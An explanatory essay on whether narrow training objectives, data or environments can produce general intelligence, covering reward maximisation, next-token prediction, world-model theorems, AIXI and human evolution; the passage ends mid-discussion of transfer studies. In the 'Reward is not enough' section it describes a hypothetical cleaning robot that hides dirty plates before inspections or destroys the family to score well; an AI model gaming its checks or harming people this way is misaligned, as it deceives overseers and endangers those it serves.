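# Can narrow training produce general intelligence? Data breadth, scale and architecture as routes to AGI

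## What counts as narrow training and as general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Several companies are trying to build one, and the president of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, believes OpenAI has already built one. Experts disagree about what kind of training produces such a system. Many think it must learn from very varied material. Others emphasize size (more data, more computation, a bigger network) or some design that current systems lack. Some suspect that a single narrow goal could be enough if a learner pursued it hard enough, because doing one difficult thing extremely well might require abilities that carry over to everything else.

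The disagreement persists partly because the leading systems are very large, learn from very varied data, and mostly share one basic design, so we can't tell from their success which of these caused it. The word "narrow" is also ambiguous, because it can describe either the training task or the training data. Developers train a language model, the kind of system inside ChatGPT, only to predict the next word, but they train it on text about almost everything. People can therefore call it proof that narrow training yields general ability, or proof of the opposite, depending on whether they look at the task or the text.

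### How a neural network learns

Nearly every AI system in this dispute is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights or parameters. The network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or text in numerical form, and passes them through layers of simple calculations to produce an answer. The weights, which determine the answer, start out random, and training adjusts them to improve the output's score on a formula called the objective.

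In a language model, the network gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that really came next. Suppose the text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.2. The loss is then about 1.61. At 0.5 it would be 0.69, and at certainty zero. A procedure called gradient descent works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it:

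θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope with respect to each weight, and η for the size of the step. Each step changes the weights very little, so training repeats it over an enormous number of examples. The formula has no term for geography, but the network comes to store the capital of France because weights that store it give a lower loss. Arguments that a narrow goal can produce broad ability start from side effects like this one.

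The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers train general-purpose systems in stages. Pretraining comes first and produces a base model. It uses the most data, billions or trillions of examples, and runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as a collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes an attempt without an example to copy, a person or a program scores it, and training makes the actions that earned reward more likely. For mathematics and programming, the score can come from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. According to the survey, improvements since early 2025 have come increasingly from these later stages and from extra computation at the time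 of use. The later stages often use much narrower material than pretraining does.

Architecture is the fixed design of a learning system: its parts, how they connect and how they learn. Most leading models use the transformer, an architecture with a mechanism called attention that picks out which parts of the input are relevant to the part being processed. An architecture also has an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others that fit the same data. A learner that has seen 1, 2, 4 could continue with 8, by doubling, or with 7, by adding one, then two, then three. Both rules fit the examples, so the learner's bias determines which one it uses. In image recognition, a convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in a picture, so it can easily recognise a shape on the right after learning it on the left. Narrower data fit more rival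 solutions, which makes the result depend more on the bias. Arguments about breadth therefore tend to overlap with arguments about architecture.

### Narrow objective, narrow data, narrow environment

Training can be narrow in its objective, its data or its environment, and it can be narrow in any one of these ways without the others. The objective is narrow when training maximizes or minimizes one fixed quantity. The data is narrow when the examples come from one domain or one kind of source. For an agent that learns by acting, the environment is narrow when it is a single setting with few kinds of situation.

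| Process | Objective | Data | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go program learning by self-play (games against itself) | Narrow: win | Narrow: its own games | Narrow: one board, one set of rules |
| Next-word predictor learning from web text | Narrow: predict the next word | Broad: most subjects people write about | None: it predicts and does not act |
| Natural selection | Narrow: leave descendants | Broad: the fates of organisms in many habitats | Broad: changing climates, predators, rivals |
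| RL on mathematics, applied to a pretrained model | Narrow: get the right answer | Narrow in this stage, broad in pretraining | Narrow: problems with checkable answers |

Language models are trained with a narrow objective on broad data, so the common remark that they come from a narrow process is true only of the objective. Nobody would expect a model trained with the same objective on railway timetables, instead of the web, to discuss medieval history.

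In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser (2026) reports an argument by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google. Agüera y Arcas grants that next-word prediction is a specific task, as chess is, but thinks it is special because doing it well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. Musser points out that language is a separate faculty in people: some patients with brain damage lose language but can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning are not so cleanly divided in language models. He may well be right about that, but his argument concerns one objective combined with text on every subject, so it doesn't support the idea that narrow data would be enough.

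The Go program is the only case in the table that is narrow in every respect, so systems like it are the real test of the strong claim. Natural selection had a simple objective, if it can be said to have one, but a very complicated world to work in. The mathematics case is the easiest to misread, because a model that gets better at legal reasoning after RL on mathematics alone may have gained a new skill that transfers, or may only be using more often a skill it already had from pretraining, which researchers call elicitation. The narrow training can fully explain the improvement only if the skill is new.

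### Many trained skills, or skills that carry over

In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguished two ways for an AI system to do well at many tasks. In the task-based approach, developers optimise the system for each task. In the generalisation-based approach, the system draws on earlier experience to handle new tasks with little or no task-specific training. Ngo compares task-based AI to electricity, a general technology that engineers still have to adapt to every use, and gives the game-playing agents of the time as examples. Ngo's example of generalisation is GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that learned to predict the next word and then achieved the best results of its day on several other language tasks without further training.

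Ngo treats the distinction as a spectrum, because the boundary between tasks is partly arbitrary. For example, AlphaZero trained by playing against itself, so playing opponents with different styles could count as the same task or a new one.

Ngo thinks the task-based approach should go far wherever data are plentiful, perhaps far enough to automate most of the work in medicine, law and mathematics. He expects it to fall short for the job of a chief executive. Setting strategy, hiring and writing speeches all depend on the industry, the company's culture, its rivals, its government, and how these will change over decades. Nobody can simulate all of that, and there are far too few chief executives to learn from, since RL often needs billions of steps for much simpler tasks. Ngo expects a system to do this job only by training on other tasks with abundant data, acquiring skills such as planning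 and fast learning, and then adapting those skills. The obstacle is scarce data rather than difficulty, since Go is also difficult but a computer can generate plenty of games to train on.

Drexler (2019) made a contrasting forecast in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He expects AI to automate human tasks step by step, including those that make up AI research. This would produce a growing collection of specialised services, including services that develop new ones. The collection as a whole would have general intelligence, even if no single agent in it did. Ngo doubts that this approach will scale that far.

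The two are closer than they look, I think it is fair to say of their premises if not of their predictions.

Drexler's service for developing new services would have to handle requests that nobody foresaw, which looks a lot like the ability Ngo calls generalisation. Whether a single system must contain that ability remains in dispute. Specialised services can also draw on broad data. Drexler's example is translation, a bounded task that would still benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry. Companies now sell one general-purpose model for summarising, programming and much else, as Ngo's view would suggest, but ChatGPT combines several models with web access and other software, which is closer to Drexler's view.

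### Two meanings of "general"

People call a system general when it is skilled at many tasks, and also when it can learn new ones. These are different properties, since a program could have ten thousand separately trained skills and be unable to learn another, while a quick learner might know very little at first. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts published definitions of AGI by this distinction and by scope, which ranges from anything at all down to the important things that humans can do.

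*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI by existing skill. Its standard is the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it adapts the test batteries that psychologists use on people to produce a score from 0% to 100%. François Chollet instead defines intelligence by learning, as efficiency in acquiring skills.

Whether a system counts as generally intelligent depends on the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the systems researchers had tested by 2025 failed the well-educated-adult standard, because they knew a great deal but had critical weaknesses such as poor long-term memory storage. Defining general intelligence by a list of skills is also open to the objection, raised in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), that a collection of narrow abilities is not obviously general intelligence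 and that no list is ever complete.

Learning is the more useful sense of general capability for the question of narrow training. In this sense, a model is generally capable if it does well on tasks unlike those it trained on, with little or no training on the new tasks. This is hard to measure in a model trained on much of the web, because it is harder to find tasks that are really unlike the training data when that data is broad. Some models have even trained on the same questions that were later used to test them.

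Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, deny that humans have general intelligence. They point out that an ordinary computer can beat Magnus Carlsen, who is widely considered the best chess player in history. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objects that they confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argues that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. The two points are compatible, because human intelligence can be general in a limited sense, which is the sense most definitions of AGI use.

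### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide for themselves. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. In March Huang had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but he didn't mention that benchmark in his September post, according to Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026).

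Neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). The society's review also reports Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. These scores are strong evidence that Astra can adapt to new puzzles, though the test's makers warn against reading a perfect score as proof of AGI.

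Even if Astra qualifies as general intelligence, we would not know what produced it, because we cannot separate the effects of scale, data breadth and architecture by looking at one model. OpenAI described the training run as its largest ever, on more than 100,000 chips, and Brockman declined to discuss the architecture in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026).

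### Four positions

The breadth position is that general capability requires training on many different domains, tasks or situations. The scale position is that roughly the methods developers already use will produce general capability, given enough data, parameters and computation. The architecture position is that present designs lack something essential that more data and computation will not supply. The fourth position is that a narrow process can produce general capability if a system is optimised enough for one objective. In the strongest version, the data and environment are narrow too.

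Brockman comes close to the scale position. In April 2026 he said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (2026) that text models were "going to go to AGI", and he told Stratechery that whether a system is a transformer or something else is a detail. Goldfeder and colleagues lean towards architecture. They favour systems built around a world model, an internal representation that predicts what will happen in an environment, but they reject the idea that any single design should win.

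Several of these views are compatible. Breadth and scale could both be necessary, and in practice they tend to grow together, since a larger sample of the web usually covers more subjects. Someone who emphasizes architecture can still think the right design would need varied experience. Someone who thinks a narrow objective suffices can also insist on broad data, which is roughly Agüera y Arcas's position, or on enormous scale. Two pairs of views conflict. If present designs lack something essential, scaling them up will not be enough. If breadth of data or environment is necessary, the strongest version of the narrow claim is false, however well a system learns to play Go.

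## Theoretical arguments that one narrow goal could or could not suffice

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), from DeepMind, the laboratory behind AlphaZero, is the best-known theoretical case for a narrow goal. It proposes that intelligence and the abilities that go with it can arise from maximising a single reward. The proposal uses ordinary RL, in which the reward at each step is one number and the agent tries to maximise the total over time.

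### One reward in a rich world

Silver and colleagues define intelligence as a flexible ability to achieve goals, and note that a reward can express a very wide range of goals, including a weighted mixture of several. A squirrel in a real wood that only has to keep its hunger down must still recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. This takes perception, motor control, planning, memory and some social skill. They infer that any behaviour that earns the most reward in such a world must include those abilities, and conjecture that a powerful RL agent in a rich enough environment would learn them in practice.

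On this view the choice of reward hardly matters. Suppose an agent earns +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent machinery or set up a company. General intelligence would arise in the same way. A fruit-eating animal lives in one environment, but it meets a new tree every day and may face injury, drought or an invasive species, so it must keep applying old experience to new circumstances.

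This argument combines a narrow reward with a varied environment. The squirrel's wood already contains the variety that other researchers want in the training data. AlphaZero's record fits this reading. Its only reward in Go was +1 for a win, and it learned openings, tactics and how to balance influence against territory. When the same algorithm trained on chess, it learned about piece mobility and king safety instead. The abilities it learned depended on the environment, and Silver and colleagues themselves describe these cases as far narrower than anything natural intelligence faces. So even if they are right, it doesn't follow that winning at Go could teach a program to do anything else.

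Critics who study RL with several objectives doubt that a single number can represent several goals. Pain needs a response at once, while hunger can wait for hours or days, so the two are hard to put on one scale. A weighted sum also fixes the trade-offs in advance. If a self-driving car were trained on a reward that mixed travel time, comfort, safety and fuel use, and fuel then became much more expensive, the developers would have to change the weights and retrain it. A car that had learned about each quantity separately could adjust immediately. This is a good reason to expect agents with one reward to be inflexible, but a weaker reason to think they could never be general. If a car could see the fuel price and trained while it rose and fell, it could learn to adjust from that variety in its environment, even with a single reward for low total cost.

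Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, finds the argument circular. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and reward measures how well an agent achieves them, then maximising reward is intelligence by definition and cannot explain it. Roitblat adds that someone can name a reward served by any ability an animal already has, but nobody can use the hypothesis to predict which abilities will appear. A mouse in a cave doesn't learn to fly and use sonar, even though that would be useful. Reward can only select among the options a learner already has, and AlphaZero's designers supplied most of the structure: the rules, the legal moves, turn-taking and a method for searching ahead.

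Critics can fairly call the definition circular, but the conjecture about what RL agents will learn is a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. The claim about selection seems too strong, because AlphaZero combined the individual moves its designers supplied into openings that were new to human players.

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, criticizes another of Silver and colleagues' examples, a kitchen robot whose only reward is cleanliness. Silver and colleagues expect the robot to need language to foresee mess from conversation, and social skill to persuade children to make less of it. Glukhov replies that it could instead destroy the utensils, the pets and the family. That would also take planning and perception, so the example mainly shows that nobody can list in advance which abilities a reward will require. Tricks that need little intelligence are a bigger problem for the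 hypothesis. Silver and colleagues suggest that a person might judge cleanliness by inspecting the kitchen occasionally, but a robot could then score well by hiding the dirty plates before each inspection.

### From the best behaviour to a learned one

Even if the best possible pebble collector would run a company, a learner that starts with random movements might never learn to do so. If reward arrives only after 40 correct choices in a row, each between two actions, there are 2⁴⁰ possible sequences, about 1.1 trillion, and an agent that chooses at random gets no feedback until it happens on the right one. The pebble reward has the opposite problem, because it gives frequent feedback that steers the learner away from founding a company. Each small improvement in picking up pebbles is rewarded at once, while the first steps towards a company bring less reward than another hour of picking.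 Training that follows immediate increases in reward can therefore stop at picking up pebbles on the beach.

Silver and colleagues concede most of this. They offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, they say the result will depend on the learning algorithm and its inductive biases, and they accept that learning will fail in some artificial environments. They respond to the shortage of hints by saying that an agent can also learn by predicting its observations and watching other agents. That is sensible engineering, but an agent that learns from predictions as well as reward no longer has a single narrow training signal.

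Silver and Sutton, two of the four, later restated the position. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they grant that language models trained on human data have become remarkably general, but they expect agents that learn mainly from their own experience to go further. TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) reports that they still think one reward, optimised very effectively, may be sufficient for broadly capable intelligence. Silver now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a company trying to build such a learner without pretraining, according to its investors Huang and Lin in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*.

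### Tasks that only a general intelligence could do perfectly

Some single tasks may require general intelligence to do perfectly, much as Agüera y Arcas claims for language. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting text can be much harder than writing it. The web probably contains lists that give the product of two primes before the primes themselves. Anyone can write such a line by choosing the primes and multiplying them, but a model must factor the product to predict the primes. Similarly, researchers write a paper's results section by recording what happened in an experiment, while a model has to work out what happened before reading it. The prediction objective can therefore reward skill beyond human ability.

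Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, similarly argued to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it, and that a good enough model could work out what a person wiser than anyone in its data would do. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares next-token prediction with predictive coding, a theory that brains learn by predicting their next sensations and build a model of the world as a result. If the theory is right, a simple predictive objective is compatible with a sophisticated mind, at least when the data are as varied as a lifetime of experience.

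The argument's weakness is that it depends on perfect prediction. Yudkowsky doesn't expect GPT models to factor large numbers, and several commenters on the essay pointed out that the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to the loss a particular system will reach. A model can get a good score by using shortcuts, meaning surface patterns that usually give the right answer. An example with invented figures shows why training finds these first. If one token in 10,000 requires real reasoning, and a model able to reason would cut its loss on that token from 5 to 0.1, its average loss over all the text would fall by 4.9 ÷ 10,000, or 0.00049. A slightly better sense of which common words go together might lower the average loss by 0.001, about twice as much.

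Shortcuts eventually stop reducing a model's loss, and the rare tokens that are hard to predict then make up more of what remains. With enough optimisation on varied text, training could therefore favour learning to reason. On narrow data, surface patterns may predict nearly every token, so learning to reason would reduce the loss very little.

### What a competent agent must have learned

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) turn the intuition that hard tasks require knowledge into a theorem in *General agents contain world models*. They assume an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other. The agent always sees the current state in full, and the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current state and the action and doesn't change over time. Each goal is a sequence, such as "reach this state, then that one", or a choice between several such sequences.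 A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, so a small δ means a highly competent agent. They assume nothing about the agent's training or architecture.

The proof recovers the agent's knowledge from its choices. Imagine a robot and a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. The robot can turn left first, in which case it succeeds if the door opens at most *k* times in ten pushes, or turn right first, in which case it succeeds if the door opens more than *k* times. For *k* = 6 a perfect agent turns right, because the chance of six or fewer openings is only 35%. For *k* = 7 it turns left, because the chance of seven or fewer is 62%. An observer who sees the choice switch at seven can infer a probability of about 0.7. Longer goals give finer estimates, and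 the error obeys

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate from the agent's choices. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 at depth 51 and 0.03 at depth 501. An agent that succeeds at long goals must therefore contain an accurate world model, whether or not its designers gave it one. The theorem leaves open whether the agent uses that model to plan.

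Agents with only short-term goals are different. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can perform perfectly on every goal that must be achieved by its next action, even though its behaviour reveals nothing about any transition probability. Roughly, an agent that must open a door with its next action has to pick the door most likely to open, but doesn't need to know the probability. The result doesn't carry over to next-word prediction, even though that seems similarly short-sighted, because a language model's output is itself a set of probabilities.

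The bound also allows shortcuts. For a transition that happens once in 1,000 times, the permitted error at depth 51 with δ = 0.1 is about 0.007, nearly seven times the true probability, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that any imperfect agent that chooses its action from the goal and the current state alone will fall below any fixed standard on some long enough goal. They therefore certify one transition at a time, and point out that an agent can succeed with a completely wrong model of parts of the world that its tasks never involve.

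The strict assumption may matter less in practice. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, yet the recovered models were accurate on average and improved with depth at about the rate in the formula. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments that agents can only partly observe. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that all these agents are told their goal. An agent that has to work out its situation from experience must hold the corresponding knowledge in memory.

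The theorem offers the narrow position some encouragement because its proof uses only a small set of simple either-or goals, and an agent that handles them has enough knowledge, in principle, to pursue any goal in that environment. But these are several goals rather than one, and the knowledge covers only that environment. A complete world model of Go, for example, is the rules of Go, which AlphaZero had from the start. Richens and colleagues also show that adapting to a changed environment requires causal knowledge that pursuing new goals in the old one does not. The main limitation is that the theorem derives an agent's knowledge from its competence, so it doesn't show which training produces a competent agent.

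### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem in learning theory limits generality of any kind. If every function from inputs to answers is equally likely, all learning algorithms have the same expected error on inputs they have not seen. David Wolpert proved this for learning in 1996 and extended the theorem to optimisation with William Macready in 1997.

For example, if four inputs, A, B, C and D, each have the answer yes or no, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible functions. Suppose a learner sees that A, B and C are all yes. Two functions still fit, "always yes" and "yes except for D", which differ only on D. Whatever the learner predicts for D is right for one and wrong for the other. The same holds for every other set of answers to A, B and C, so over all 16 functions any learner gets the fourth answer right exactly eight times. More data doesn't help with the inputs that remain unseen. With 20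 inputs and 15 known answers, 32 functions still fit, and for each unseen input 16 of them give yes and 16 give no.

Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem against definitions of AGI that cover anything computable. They add that a system with finite energy would have almost none for each of infinitely many tasks. This is an argument against universal ability, but AGI in the usual sense only has to match people, and the problems people care about are a small and unusually orderly subset of all possible problems. The theorem does rule out generalisation from data alone, so a learner that succeeds beyond its training examples must have an inductive bias that happens to suit the world.

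### Preferring simple explanations

One candidate for such a bias is a preference for simplicity. Ray Solomonoff made the idea exact in the 1960s. Solomonoff induction considers every computer program that reproduces the data so far, and gives each program *q* the weight

w(q) = 2^(−ℓ(q))

where ℓ(q) is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight. In the example above, suppose that "always yes" takes 5 bits to write and "yes except for D" takes 9. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/512, a ratio of 16 to 1, so the learner predicts yes for D with a probability of 16/17, or 94%. This escapes the theorem because it drops the assumption that all functions are equally likely. If the world really favoured complicated rules, the learner would do worse than chance.

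In 2000 Marcus Hutter combined this method with reward to define AIXI, an idealised agent. AIXI weighs every program that could be generating its observations and rewards, works out how each would respond to its possible actions, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Its objective is as narrow as the squirrel's, yet it is general in the learning sense before it has any experience, so its generality comes from its design rather than from broad training. This suggests that one goal could be enough for a learner with the right inductive bias and unlimited computation.

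AIXI assumes unlimited computation, and no computer can run it exactly because no procedure can determine in general what every program will eventually output. Hutter defined a version that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time, but a limit of 100 bits, about the length of a twelve-letter word, still allows some 10³⁰ programs. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. A rougher approximation that handles only a restricted class of environments has had some success at simple games, including a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze.

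The bias is also less neutral than it looks, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Hutter and Jan Leike showed in 2015 that every possible way of acting satisfies one kind of optimality claimed for AIXI, and that another kind depends on the choice of language. Someone still has to choose an inductive bias by picking a language that suits the world.

### Whether human intelligence is general

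If every learner has a bias, people have one too. Goldfeder and colleagues call human generality an illusion and say we feel general because we cannot perceive our blind spots. They find the usual case for human generality circular, since people define generality by what people can do and then conclude that people are general. They also cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking is easy for people and hard for computers while chess is the reverse. They take it as a sign that human ability is fitted to survival in the physical world.

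Their argument from the number of possible problems is correct but proves less than it seems to. A grid of ten by ten black or white squares can show 2¹⁰⁰ different pictures, and almost every rule for sorting those pictures into two groups has no description shorter than a list of all the answers. No brain or other physical system could learn such a rule, and nobody has a use for one, so failing to learn one hardly counts against human generality. Their chess example is stronger because chess has plenty of structure, and it shows that human intelligence has limits even on orderly problems. Still, a person who has never seen a chessboard can learn to play passably in an afternoon, and people can do the same with many other activities that had no part in their ancestors' survival. This ability to pick up new tasks is what narrow training would have to produce.

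## Evidence from human evolution and human learning

People are the clearest example of a general intelligence that nobody designed, so both sides of the dispute appeal to them. The argument from evolution is that natural selection favours whichever genes leave the most copies, and for nearly all of human history people reproduced while hunting, gathering and dealing with one another in small groups. Being able to do calculus did not help them have more children, yet the brains that evolved this way can do calculus and have put people on the Moon. A simple criterion therefore produced abilities that reach far beyond the conditions in which it operated, and training hard enough on one objective might do the same.

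### Three uses of the same facts

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks how much a machine would gain by improving its own intelligence. He finds it amazing that people can program computers with brains that evolved to make bows and arrows. His main conclusion is that human brains are badly suited to such work, so a better design could go well beyond them. He also stresses how crude natural selection is. A mutation that raises its carrier's reproductive success by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading to everyone in a population of *N*, and when it does, it takes about

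2 ln(*N*) / *s*

generations. With a 3% advantage and half a million individuals, that is a 6% chance and 875 generations. If a search this blind could arrive at general intelligence, then enough optimisation can substitute for understanding how intelligence works. How much is enough is another matter, since evolution had whole populations and hundreds of millions of years.

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares expects some AI system to become good at physics, bioengineering and psychology without training for its most impressive feats, just as people reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineers. He reasons that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so a learner that improves at them will tend towards general competence. His main worry is that the system's goals would not carry over as well as its abilities.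 His argument starts from broad rather than narrow training, since the imaginary company in his example trains its AI in lots of video games and simulated worlds.

Ngo treats evolution and childhood as two rounds of training, almost entirely on tasks other than the ones adults do for a living. He thinks people were fortunate that the resulting skills were not too specific to ancestral life. He singles out abstraction, the ability to extract what different situations have in common, which would be hard to acquire without encountering different situations. He allows that some feature of the ancestral environment, such as an arms race in social skill, may have been essential, but he expects that developers could recreate most such features.

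None of the three claims that narrow data or a narrow environment would be enough.

### Only the criterion was narrow

Our ancestors lived in a varied world, and even the criterion for natural selection was less fixed than it looks, because selection usually depends on success relative to others in the same population. A gene variant whose carriers leave 1.2 surviving offspring on average still becomes less common relative to a rival whose carriers leave 1.5. The standard rises as competitors improve, much as AlphaZero faced a stronger opponent as it improved by playing against itself.

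A defender of the argument can fairly reply that this variety didn't include calculus, so training need not cover every task a learner will later manage. But we can't infer from this how uniform an environment could be and still produce a general learner, because our only example developed in a varied one.

Other animals are also a problem for the argument. They evolved under the same criterion, many in equally varied surroundings, but none does mathematics. Something else must have mattered, perhaps the design of the brain, its size, social life, language or luck. Yudkowsky points out that the human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's but has much the same overall anatomy. He attributes most of the difference in ability to better algorithms. He argues that selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if size had been enough, humans would probably have evolved from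 ape-like ancestors in much less time. This indirect evidence suggests that scale alone was not the explanation.

### A brain that still has to learn

Genes specify a brain that can learn, but a person needs years of learning to be able to do calculus. The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that this makes evolution a bad model for AI training. He conservatively assumes that a brain makes two learning updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while natural selection adjusts the genes once. On this view, evolution resembles a search for a good learning system, and childhood resembles the training run. A modern student is a new copy of that learning system, and the classroom is part of its training rather than a new setting to which a mind trained on the savannah has generalised.

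I don't see a good answer to this as far as the data are concerned. People who can do calculus have usually had lessons in it, on top of a childhood of very broad experience. A more modest claim still holds, which is that selection produced a brain capable of learning calculus even though that ability was never selected for. If general capability means being able to learn new tasks, this is a success for a narrow criterion. But it came from comparing the whole lives of huge numbers of individuals, each of whom learned from scratch. Pope notes that AI developers work quite differently, because they get better results by using most of their computation on one large model than by dividing it among millions of small ones.

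### How much culture explains

Someone also had to invent calculus without being taught it. Pope attributes such achievements to culture. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, but people pass some of it on. Even if only one part in 10,000 of a generation's learning survived, that would be equivalent to 120,000 updates per generation, compared with one for the genes. This figure assumes that an update in a brain and a step of natural selection are worth about the same, which nobody can check, but the gap is so large that the assumption could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion.

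*Homo sapiens* appeared around 300,000 years ago, farming around 12,000 years ago and writing more than 5,000 years ago, so people had brains much like ours long before they had algebra. These dates fit Pope's conclusion that people became so versatile by steadily widening what each generation could learn from. If he is right, human history supports the breadth position more than the narrow one.

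Yudkowsky had discussed this question ten years earlier. He grants that no single brain achieved the use of electricity, and that speech and writing let thinking build up over centuries. But he argues that even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from one brain to another, they would probably never understand linear algebra, even in a million years. He presents this as one argument in a long debate and doesn't settle how to divide the credit between brains and culture. Soares mentions the objection from culture but declines to argue the point.

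Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, doubts that anyone understands the role of culture well enough to draw Pope's conclusion. Many animals pass on information outside their genes, through teaching, imitation, hormones before birth, or changes to the landscape such as beaver dams. In two areas of the monkey brain, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another perform it, which seems useful for imitation. If passing on more learning was so valuable and animals already had the means to do it, it is odd that other species gained so little from it. Kulveit thinks something more specific may have set humans apart, such as symbolic language, fire or easier cooperation. We also can't identify the cause by looking at what is unusual about people today, since thousands of generations have evolved within human culture. In the same way, the many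 differences between chihuahuas and wolves don't explain how wolves became dogs.

Pope's supporters answer that only symbolic language can convey general knowledge about the world, which a dam or a copied movement cannot. That seems right, but it changes the explanation from how much information a species passes on to what kind it can pass on. It also does not explain why only one species developed such a language.

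Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, finds a different gap in Pope's account. He argues that passing ideas on is not enough, because people must also pick out the good ones and build on them without limit. Mathematicians shut in a building for a month with pens and paper would produce new mathematics without receiving any new data. Byrnes attributes this to their sense of whether an idea is coherent, which improves with use. This is a useful correction to the breadth position, because broad inherited knowledge explains how a student learns calculus but not how its inventors went beyond what they had inherited.

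### One success, and who is left to notice it

Soares calls humans the only real example we can observe of intelligence being developed. It is hard to generalise from one example, and this one is also biased, because only a species that became intelligent can ask how intelligence evolves. If the same kind of selection had failed to produce intelligence on a billion planets, no one there could report the failure.

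Yudkowsky illustrates the bias with a crowd of lockpickers. Each has five hours to open five locks, and every lock takes more than five hours on average. For the lucky few who succeed, a lock that normally takes a hundred hours will have taken about as long as one that normally takes ten, because anyone who was slow at either failed. The time a step took on Earth may therefore be a very poor guide to how hard it was. But steps that depended on great luck should be spread fairly evenly over the history of life, and the few million years between *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, and modern people are too short to fit that pattern. Yudkowsky thinks the luck more probably came earlier, in the origin of life or of multicellular organisms.

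If so, the last stretch from ape-like minds to human ones was probably not a fluke. But that doesn't help much in judging how likely a narrow criterion is to succeed from the beginning, because steps that were hard for evolution may be easy for engineers, and vice versa. For example, living things have almost never evolved a freely rotating wheel, but engineers found it easy to make.

### Whether practice at one thing improves others

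Evolution bears on how a general learner might arise. Psychologists have studied the more tractable question of how intensive practice at one thing affects someone who is already a general learner. They distinguish near transfer, in which practice improves performance on a similar task, from far transfer, in which it improves performance on a task that looks very different. For example, learning to drive one car helps a person drive another, but it probably doesn't help them learn Latin.

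Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested people on one task, trained them on a related one until they had clearly improved, and then retested them on the first. In one experiment, people practised judging the area of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. All but one improved less on other shapes than on shapes like those they had practised. In another experiment, people practised marking every word on a page that contained both *e* and *s*, and were tested on other kinds of words before and after.

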